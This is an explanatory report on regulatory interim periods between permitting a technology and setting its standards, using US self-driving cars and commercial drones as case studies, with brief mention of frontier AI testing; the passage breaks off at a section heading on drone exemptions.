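# Regulatory interim periods: what happens between permitting a technology and writing its standards

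## What is an interim period between permission and standards?

An interim period is the time between a legal decision on whether people may use a technology and the date when the standards it must meet take effect. The US Congress began one for civilian drones in February 2012, when it ordered the Department of Transportation to plan for their safe integration into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. At the time, there were no rules written specifically for these drones. The deadlines in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012) allowed the last of those rules to come out as late as December 2015, after the integration date.

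Gaps like this are common because a legislature can decide in one vote whether to allow a technology, but working out what the technology must be able to do takes years and often requires data that can only come from use. Self-driving cars, medical devices and online lending have all gone through such a period in the United States. Governments now face the same problem with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law defines them differently.

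### Statutes, rules, standards and guidance

When legislators pass a law, called a statute, they tend to write down the aim and name an agency to work out the details in rules. For drones that agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety. US lawyers use "rule" and "regulation" interchangeably. A valid rule is as binding as the statute behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's 1987 statement that the agency "stands in the place of Congress and makes law."

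A standard is a specific, testable requirement that a product or activity must meet. "A car must stop from 100 kilometers per hour within 70 meters" is a standard because an engineer with a test track can check whether a given car meets it, whereas "cars must have adequate brakes" is a general duty to be safe. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the word more loosely to include voluntary and qualitative documents. The report's term for showing that a product meets a standard is conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspection, auditing and certification.

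Private bodies write many of the standards in use. The International Organization for Standardization alone has more than 24,000. These standards become binding only when a statute, rule or contract refers to them, and agencies rely heavily on such references. Speakers at the Georgetown workshop explained that OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, builds on existing work by consensus bodies and does not intend its standards to be novel.

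EU legislators routinely put general requirements into a law and leave the technical detail to European standards organizations. Once the EU cites one of the resulting texts in its Official Journal, that text becomes a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. If the committee writing a standard runs late, companies can face a legal requirement with no agreed way to show that they meet it.

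Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or how the agency intends to act. It doesn't bind the public the way a rule does, and the agency can usually issue it without first asking for comments, so it is a quick way to fill a gap. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, includes guidance documents among the agency actions that go to the White House for possible review before publication, which has made issuing guidance a little slower.

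Congress delegates so much authority mainly because agencies have technical expertise it lacks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress also keeps the power to amend the statute or repeal a rule it dislikes. Critics object that voters cannot remove the officials who write the rules, and that those officials may depart from what Congress intended. More precise statutes reduce such departures, but they are hard to write when the technology is new.

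The expertise argument also depends on the agency having expertise. Delegating to an agency without it moves the problem but doesn't solve it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, complained in 2026 that the Trump administration had done no preparatory work on AI and had not hired the experts the job requires.

### How a US agency writes a rule

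Rulemaking is the process by which an agency turns a statute into detailed, binding rules. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure, and successive presidents have added White House review. *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a summary from ATF, the federal firearms and explosives agency, divides the process into ten steps, two of which involve the White House.

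The agency begins with a draft. Sometimes Congress has told it to write the rule and set a schedule. More often the agency picks its own priorities, prompted by accidents, petitions, lawsuits or new data. If it knows too little to draft anything, it can publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a formal request for information that adds another round to the process.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then conducts the first White House review of drafts it considers "significant." A draft qualifies if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or may raise novel legal or policy issues, as the first rule for a new technology often will. OIRA checks the agency's estimate of costs and benefits and collects objections from other agencies. Independent agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and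 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, were exempt until 2025, when President Trump made them subject to review. Clark gave them until April 21, 2025, to comply in full. A review generally ends within 90 days, and OIRA can extend it once by 30 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025).

The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) gives 30 to 60 days as the usual comment period, and 180 days or more for complex rules. The agency has to base its decision on the whole record, including data, expert opinion and the comments, rather than on a count of comments for and against. It also has to answer the major criticisms in writing. If the comments reveal a serious problem, the agency may publish a revised proposal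 and invite comments again, or it may abandon the rule.

A draft final rule goes back to OIRA, which may need only 45 days to review it if it has seen the text before. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 days later if it is a major rule, which gives Congress time to reject it. Companies may not have to comply even then, because a final rule can set a separate compliance date. In practice, the interim period lasts until that date.

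The steps of this procedure that have a set length add up to 300 days: two 90-day reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day delay before a major rule takes effect. Yet speakers told the Georgetown workshop that an OSHA rule passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. OSHA may be an extreme case, and the figure comes from the speakers rather than a count of rules. Still, the gap suggests that most of the delay is in the steps without a set length, such as gathering evidence, drafting and working through the comments.

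An agency that can show "good cause," such as an emergency, can shorten the process by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication, and collecting comments afterward. A court may compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. A court may also strike down a finished rule because the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required procedure, and the wait can then start again. Congress can forbid an agency to spend any money on a particular rule.

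### Default-permit, default-deny and four kinds of gap

While standards are pending, a default rule has to determine whether people may use the technology. Under default-permit, they may use it unless an authority stops them. Under default-deny, they may not use it until standards exist or an authority gives permission.

The default often comes from older law rather than a deliberate choice by legislators. Legislators mostly wrote US traffic codes assuming that a car has a human driver, so the codes had few rules against driverless cars. Aviation law, however, already required permission for aircraft in general, including drones.

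The same choice arises in how a single product reaches the market. With self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standards and the authority checks afterward. American carmakers bring out new models this way. With premarket approval, an authority must judge the evidence of safety and effectiveness before anyone sells the product, as the Food and Drug Administration does for the riskiest new medical devices. Without a standard, a maker cannot certify that its product complies, and the authority has very little to check afterward.

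In practice interim periods have taken four forms:

1. People may use the technology while standards are pending. Self-driving cars carried passengers on American roads before any federal standard for how well such a car must drive.
2. Nobody may use it until the standards exist. Congress legalized the sale of shares to the general public through crowdfunding websites in 2012, but companies had to wait for the Securities and Exchange Commission to write the rules.
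3. The general prohibition stands, and an authority grants exemptions, meaning permission, case by case, to do what the general rule forbids. Section 333 of the 2012 drone law let the Secretary of Transportation clear certain drones to fly before the rulemaking was complete.
4. A gate is in operation, but the authority has not published the criteria for passing it. The US government's arrangement for testing frontier AI models before release is the current example.

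President Trump set up that last, least familiar form on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyberattack and defense skills to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order calls the framework voluntary and says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

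Officials finished the framework in August. They planned to share its details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for information about the framework and its legal basis. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the case. The parties reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

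On paper, the framework is plainly default-permit rather than default-deny, since a developer can decline to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only." The answer depends on what happens to a company that refuses, which outsiders can't determine from the order alone. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something the public did not know.

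### What authorities and courts can do in the meantime

The lack of a standard does not leave a technology outside the law. Several tools work during the gap:

- Recalls: a regulator with the power to order them can make a manufacturer repair or withdraw a dangerous product, even one that breaks no written standard.
- Liability suits: people whom the product injures can sue, and a court decides after the event whether the maker took reasonable care.
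- Incident reporting: companies have to tell the regulator about crashes, injuries or malfunctions, which also gives the regulator data for writing the standard.
- Temporary permission: an authority lets particular users operate for a limited time and under conditions, and withdraws the permission if things go badly.
- Enforcement discretion: an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule that is legally in force, usually because the rule fits the new technology poorly.

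Most of these measures depend on somebody noticing a harm that has already happened. Temporary permission does not, but it takes agency staff time for every applicant. Unlike the rest, enforcement discretion loosens control, and a later administration can reverse it without a rulemaking.

Legislators have two more choices about how the period ends. They can set a backstop date, a fixed date on which obligations begin whether or not the standards are ready. They can also decide what happens to products already on the market. Grandfathering lets those products, or the firms behind them, continue under the old terms when new rules arrive. Congress grandfathered many medical devices in 1976. This approach spares existing users a sudden withdrawal, but it also lets the products with the least evidence behind them stay on sale the longest.

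### Limits of the evidence

Knowledge of interim periods comes from a few cases, mostly ones that are well documented because of a lawsuit, an audit or a public scandal. Gaps that closed without trouble left much less to read. Choosing cases for other reasons brings its own bias. Narayanan and colleagues drew lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices, and the organizers had looked for fields with well-established standards. That choice makes sense for learning how standards get written, but it reveals little about fields where standards never arrived.

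Nobody has run a controlled comparison of the same technology under both defaults either. American states treated self-driving cars differently, but the states that welcomed them early also differed from the others in weather, roads and how much they wanted the industry. Comparing cars with drones is worse, because the agency, the statute and the technology differ as well as the default.

The length of an interim period depends on which standard is taken as its end. Standards tend to be issued in stages, and the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* still describes the full integration of drones that Congress asked for in 2012 as work in progress. Counting to the first general rule for small drones gives a much shorter period than counting to the last rule.

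Harms differ so much between fields that ranking defaults by safety record would mean very little. A drone accident usually hurts few people, at a known place and time. A faulty implant can go unnoticed for years, and a bad loan causes financial loss rather than deaths. Some feared harms from frontier AI, such as cyberattacks on many systems at once, could be far larger than anything that happened while drone or crowdfunding rules were pending. The older cases are therefore probably a better guide to how long agencies take and how companies behave while they wait than to how much damage could occur before AI standards are written.

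## What happened when self-driving cars were allowed before there were standards for driving?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities from Phoenix to Miami, but no federal standard yet sets how well their software must drive. Congress never voted for this arrangement. It came about because the federal government regulates vehicles while the states regulate drivers, and driving software did not fit clearly into either category.

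### Why US law permits self-driving cars by default

The federal government regulates cars, while the states regulate the people who drive them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the first of which date from 1967 and which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and seat belts. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards before the vehicles enter the market, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). State motor vehicle departments test and license people to drive, and the police enforce the traffic code.

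Neither federal nor state regulators were responsible for testing how well a computer drove. An ordinary Volvo still met the federal standards after a company fitted it with sensors and processors, and most states had no statute prohibiting software from steering it.

NHTSA can use recalls to address safety defects in driving software because it classes automated driving systems as motor vehicle equipment (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). The agency usually learns of a defect only when something goes wrong on a road.

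A company that builds a car with no steering wheel or pedals cannot truthfully certify that the car meets NHTSA's safety standards, because some of the standards require parts that only a human driver would use, such as a hand- or foot-operated brake control. Under Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations, the company can petition for a temporary exemption, for instance by showing that the car is as safe overall as one that complies. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

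The United States therefore applies both defaults at once, depending on whether a car has controls for a human driver and regardless of how well its software drives. Under default-permit, a company can convert an ordinary car to drive itself without asking NHTSA, as long as the controls stay in place. Under default-deny, a car built without those controls needs an exemption.

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap on exempt vehicles in stages to 100,000 a year and required manufacturers to file safety assessments. The Senate's companion bill stalled. No later bill had raised the cap by July 2026, when NHTSA granted an exemption under the existing limit.

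### California, Arizona and Britain

Without a federal rule for driving, each state could write its own or have none. A 2012 California law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to regulate testing. The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered cars with a safety driver ready to take over. Rules for testing with nobody in the driver's seat took effect in April 2018. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, received the first permit under them that October (Frost, 2018, *Waymo gets permission for fully-driverless vehicle testing on public roads in California*).

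The conditions were mostly procedural. A company had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police, keep in communication with passengers and monitor its cars at all times (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*). At the time, another 60 manufacturers held permits to test with safety drivers.

In September 2021, the California DMV issued Waymo and Cruise deployment permits, which let companies offer their services commercially. Testing permits, by contrast, limit what a company can earn from the public (California DMV, 2021). Companies also need authorization from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV decides where a company may operate, and in November 2025 it let Waymo expand beyond the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles, CBS News reported. None of these permits sets a test of driving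 skill comparable to a braking test, but the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the ones it issues.

In a 2015 executive order, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support testing of self-driving cars. Companies with a safety driver on board needed no special permit. In a second order, on March 1, 2018, he asked companies that wanted to run empty cars for a written statement that the cars would obey traffic law and could bring themselves to a safe stop.

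In December 2016, Uber began giving rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco and refused to apply for a testing permit, arguing that a car with a safety driver did not need one. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within days. Uber then trucked its fleet to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed it.

Britain legislated before it had any commercial driverless service, though trials with a safety driver were already lawful. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company needs official authorization before its car legally counts as self-driving. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for driving offenses that occur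 while the system is in control.

Ministers have yet to finish the regulations and guidance that will contain almost all the detail. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for small pilot services from spring 2026. On that schedule, Britain's interim period would last a little over three years, with the general prohibition in place throughout. That is short by American standards, but the hardest step, turning "careful and competent" into something an engineer can test, is still to come.

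### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, spent 20 months on the case. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events in the crash almost to the hundredth of a second.

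The system's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 45 miles per hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, and never predicted that her path would cross the car's. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation files that Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time the system registered that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. Uber had left emergencies to the human operator and had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

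The operator was looking down at her cell phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The brakes could have stopped the car in time. A car that can stop from 100 kilometers per hour within 70 meters needs less than 40 meters to stop from 45 miles per hour (72 kilometers per hour), and this one had around 110 meters from the moment of detection. Federal standards covered how well the brakes worked but not whether the software would use them.

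The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Arizona could stop a company quickly even though it set few conditions on testing, but it had required very little of Uber beforehand that might have revealed the missing pedestrian logic or the idle emergency brake.

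The NTSB thought an application form could have exposed the safety problems. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and evaluate each one.

NHTSA declined to adopt the NTSB's recommendations. Its voluntary guidance already invited companies to publish assessments on 12 topics, including cybersecurity and how a car falls back to a safe state. In a letter to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) wrote that it was "not aware of any consensus" among developers on how to judge such information for safety. It said it would reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement.

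This argument has some merit, since an agency that collects reports it cannot assess may give the public the impression that it has approved them. But NHTSA was treating the lack of a standard as a reason not to collect the information it could have used to write one, and meanwhile the companies kept most of that information to themselves.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

California's permits did not prevent a serious crash either. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car began to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

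Cruise's statements to NHTSA are on record because the company later admitted to a federal crime. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call the morning after the crash and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which NHTSA required within one day, that also omitted the dragging. It gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day. Another report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the account.

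The California DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, on October 24. Cruise then lost much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). Federal penalties took about a year. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November the company agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervised compliance in exchange for a deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

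Both federal penalties were for the reports of the collision. No federal standard described what a driverless car should do after a collision, so neither penalty covered the car pulling over with a person under it. A state official stopped the cars by suspending their permit, which did not require first proving a breach of any technical requirement.

### The federal crash-reporting order

The crash report that Cruise falsified existed only because of an order NHTSA had issued two years earlier. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's information on such crashes had been limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. In June 2021 it ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes, using its power to demand information from companies, which is much quicker than writing a rule.

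The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a person has to stay fully engaged in the driving. An automated driving system, Levels 3 to 5, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash if either kind was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, even if the system switched off just before impact.

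NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2023 version added a five-day report, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Under the current version, in force since June 16, 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to the hospital or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly, generally when the damage exceeds $1,000. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting duty lapses in April 2028, three years after the current version was issued, unless NHTSA renews it.

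The 2025 changes spared companies duplicate reports and gave a company in Cruise's position five days to submit its first report, instead of one. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the nonprofit product-testing organization Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order, which one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended abolishing. But it objected that the new version drops some reporting and does little about crashes that companies fail to report. It also criticized the rule that lets companies claim confidentiality for the written account of a crash, which is often the most informative part for outsiders.

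NHTSA's crash-reporting order works fairly well for alerting the agency to individual crashes. NHTSA gets prompt notice and can investigate, and by 2023 it had used the data to press makers into several voluntary recalls. But the data is nearly useless by itself for measuring safety. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. Companies whose cars transmit detailed data learn of more crashes than companies that wait for customers to complain, so they report more. Some crashes appear twice, and first reports often contain unverified information. A ranking of companies by number of reports would therefore mostly reflect their mileage and record-keeping.

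### How safely the cars have driven

Waymo publishes its own mileage. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The method, which Waymo's researchers have also described in a journal, takes the number of crashes of the kind the company reports to NHTSA and divides it by the company's own count of miles. The crash rate for human drivers comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. The researchers adjust that rate for the streets where Waymo drives and for the many small crashes that people never report to the police.

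That last adjustment is an estimate that raises the human crash rate, which favors Waymo. Outsiders can check the crash reports more easily than the mileage. The comparison is with human drivers in general, including drunk ones and those in old cars with few safety features, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. The 270 million miles are too few to conclude much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance.

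Even so, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no safer than people, and none of these objections accounts for an error close to that size. This is the best evidence that permitting the cars by default did some good. If the United States had kept them off the road until a driving standard existed, human drivers would have injured people in crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. But this evidence covers only one company, and the same default also allowed Uber's cars on the road in 2018. Federal law did not distinguish between the two companies.

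### School buses, construction zones and the freeway bar

An average over millions of miles can also hide specific situations that the software handles badly. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses and drove through highway construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called on the whole industry to stop its cars from getting in the way of firefighters and other emergency crews. Most of these incidents fall outside the crash-reporting order, which covers only physical impacts. If a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the company does not have to report it to NHTSA, although the agency can still open an investigation if it learns of the incident another way.

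Officials used the interim tools one after another when Waymo cars drove into construction zones. After Waymo vehicles entered active work zones on May 18, 2026, California imposed restrictions, and Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled thousands of vehicles. The cars later returned to the freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three of them entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. Another Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic.

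The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways effective November 11, six days after the Route 101 incident. A spokesperson told KQED that the recurring incursions were an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo could still use city streets, and it says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

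California's permit system produced a quick, narrow response that matched the size of the problem. Waymo's recall worked less well. A recall normally ends when the manufacturer has applied its remedy, and Waymo's remedy was supposed to keep its cars out of construction zones. There was no federal test of whether a car can recognize a closed lane, so the real test of the remedy was to put the cars back on the road.

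California tightened its rules in the spring of 2026. Police can now cite driverless cars, and emergency officials can order a company to clear its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars break such an order could have its permit restricted or suspended. The DMV also raised its criteria for safety readiness and set standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely, according to Sierra Daily News. Most of these rules address situations that had already caused trouble on the streets.

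### Zoox, Tesla and the missing pedals

Waymo adapted existing cars, but two other companies built vehicles with no controls for a human driver. These designs conflicted with the federal equipment standards, and the two companies handled the conflict differently.

Zoox, owned by Amazon, makes a carriage with two rows of inward-facing seats. The company originally self-certified the vehicle, and NHTSA investigated. In 2025 the agency closed the investigation and let Zoox run demonstrations under a separate exemption program, which the Trump administration had just opened to vehicles made in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). Zoox also petitioned under Part 555 for permission to charge fares.

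NHTSA granted Zoox's petition in July 2026, the first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls. According to *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026), Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years and may not sell any to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave. The agency had concluded that the vehicle was as safe as one that met the waived standards.

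On September 3, 2026, without waiting for an exemption, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification and, among other things, how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

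Tesla argues that federal rules about manual controls do not apply to a car that no human will ever drive, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. The argument has some logic, since nobody would use a brake pedal in such a car, but NHTSA rejected part of it in a 2016 letter to Google. The agency accepted that software could count as the "driver" for some purposes, but held that a car without a foot-operated brake would need a rule change or an exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's move "gobsmacking," as quoted by Bode (2026) in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*.

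Self-certification let Tesla put its cars into service first and defend its certification later. Tesla now faces an inquiry, while the company that asked for permission has a cap and extra reporting duties. If NHTSA ends the inquiry without consequences, the next maker will have little reason to file a petition.

The agency may remove the problem by changing its rules before it settles the case. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles built only for automated driving, but to keep the stopping-distance requirements (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). The proposal is one of eight rulemakings that NHTSA began within a year, on subjects including windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. The old standards stay in force until that work is complete.

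### The planned standard for driving

Those eight rulemakings mostly remove rules about parts. There is still no standard for the driving itself, and work on one is at an earlier stage. Morrison said in July 2026 that NHTSA would first ask the public and the industry to help it identify "behavioral competencies," things an automated car must be able to do, along with tests to measure them. He wants manufacturers to know for certain whether their vehicles pass. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on the day the Cybercab entered service, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles.

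In 2020, NHTSA said that nobody knew how to do something much like this. Six more years on the road have at least supplied a list of situations to test, such as a stopped school bus, a closed lane, or a fire engine that needs room. But when a standard is based on past failures, companies can tune their software to the listed situations, and the next failure may well be one that nobody listed. Herzberg's death was such a case, because she was crossing where Uber's engineers had not provided for pedestrians.

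Officials want to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If they do, the first federal standard for driving will arrive more than 16 years after California's legislature told its DMV to regulate self-driving cars. Companies may get more time to comply.

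## What happened when commercial drones were forbidden until the rules were written?

Unlike self-driving cars, commercial drones in the United States were forbidden by default. From 2007 the FAA held that nobody could fly one for business without specific permission. Companies in the continental United States could not get that permission for small drones until September 2014, and general rules took effect in August 2016. Meanwhile, anyone could fly the same drone for fun without permission.

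### The 2007 policy notice

The FAA set out its position in a February 2007 policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Government agencies had to obtain a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization, which covers a particular flight operation. Private operators had to obtain an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's confirmation that an aircraft is fit to fly. Hobbyists could still rely on a 1981 advisory circular, voluntary guidance that recommended staying below 400 feet.

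This amounted to a ban for businesses. The FAA was issuing only experimental airworthiness certificates for drones, for purposes such as research and crew training. It had issued five, and the holders could not fly for pay. Some companies had been flying commercially by relying on the advice for hobbyists, and the FAA's notice told them that the advice did not cover them.

In the same notice, the FAA announced a review of whether small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight could have their own category, possibly with no airworthiness certificate. The rule it finished nine years later took much the same approach.

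### What Congress ordered in 2012

Congress lost patience in February 2012 and set the September 2015 deadline for integrating drones into the national airspace. It also set earlier deadlines that have attracted less attention. According to the text in the Congressional Record, the Department of Transportation had a year to submit a plan and another 18 months to publish a final rule for small drones, those under 55 pounds. On that schedule, the department would have published the rule by August 2014.

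The exemption power in Section 333 was supposed to work faster. The department had 180 days, until August 2012, to decide which drones, if any, qualified, but the FAA didn't use the power until two years after that deadline.

In Section 336, Congress instead barred the FAA from making any rule about a model aircraft flown purely for recreation, provided the flyer followed a national hobby organization's safety guidelines, gave way to crewed aircraft and warned any airport within five miles. The FAA could still act against a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft.

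All the dates in the 2012 law were deadlines for officials. None was a backstop date, so when September 30, 2015 passed without full integration, commercial operators still had to ask for permission one at a time.

### The Pirker case

The ban on commercial flying rested on a policy notice, which is guidance and not a rule. The FAA's first case against a drone operator showed how uncertain the ban's legal basis was.

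In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a five-pound styrofoam drone around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video, according to AFP's *Drone entrepreneur settles US 'reckless flying' case* (2015). The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with traffic in it, under a crane, close to an active heliport and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency ordered him to pay $10,000 for careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

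Pirker appealed to the NTSB, which also hears challenges to FAA penalties. On March 6, 2014, an NTSB judge threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft separately, and that if every flying object counted as an "aircraft," federal rules would apply to a person throwing a paper plane.

The full Board reversed him that November. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), it held that the legal definition of an aircraft covers any device used for flight, with or without a person aboard, so the rule against reckless flying applied to Pirker. The Board sent the case back for a hearing on how Pirker had flown rather than restoring the fine, and he settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting guilt (Thompson Coburn's *FAA settles trail-blazing drone case for $1,100* (2015)).

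For eight months, the only ruling on the question had gone against the FAA. In November the Board confirmed the agency's power over dangerous flying, but declined to decide whether the FAA could use a policy notice to stop someone from flying a drone carefully for money.

### How a Section 333 exemption worked

Six film and television production companies received the first exemptions on September 25, 2014, four months after applying. Their law firm, Cooley, called the exemptions the first approvals for any commercial use of small drones in the continental United States (*FAA to Allow Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles for Film Industry*, 2014).

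The process had three steps. The Secretary of Transportation first used Section 333 to find that the drones needed no airworthiness certificate. The FAA then exempted each company from particular regulations on matters such as manuals, maintenance and equipment. As with the Part 555 exemptions for cars, the applicant had to show that safety would not suffer. Finally, the operator needed a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization for the airspace. Until March 2015, operators had to apply separately for each block of airspace, and each application could take 60 days, according to AviationPros' *It’s (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333*.

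The film companies promised to use licensed private pilots, keep the drone in sight and fly only over a closed set. The FAA accepted those terms but also required an inspection before every flight and banned flying at night, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014).

The pilot license requirement was the most awkward condition. A private pilot certificate takes at least 40 hours of flight time in crewed aircraft, which teaches weather and airspace but very little about steering a small drone around a film set. Section 333 let the department waive airworthiness certificates but did not mention pilot certificates, and the FAA had no license designed for drone pilots. The FAA later accepted a sport pilot certificate, a license for small planes that is easier to get. In December 2016, months after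 a drone license had become available, people flying under older exemptions still needed at least a sport pilot certificate, according to sUAS News' *The Federal Aviation Authority makes changes to 333 operations* (2016).

### How exemptions became the regime

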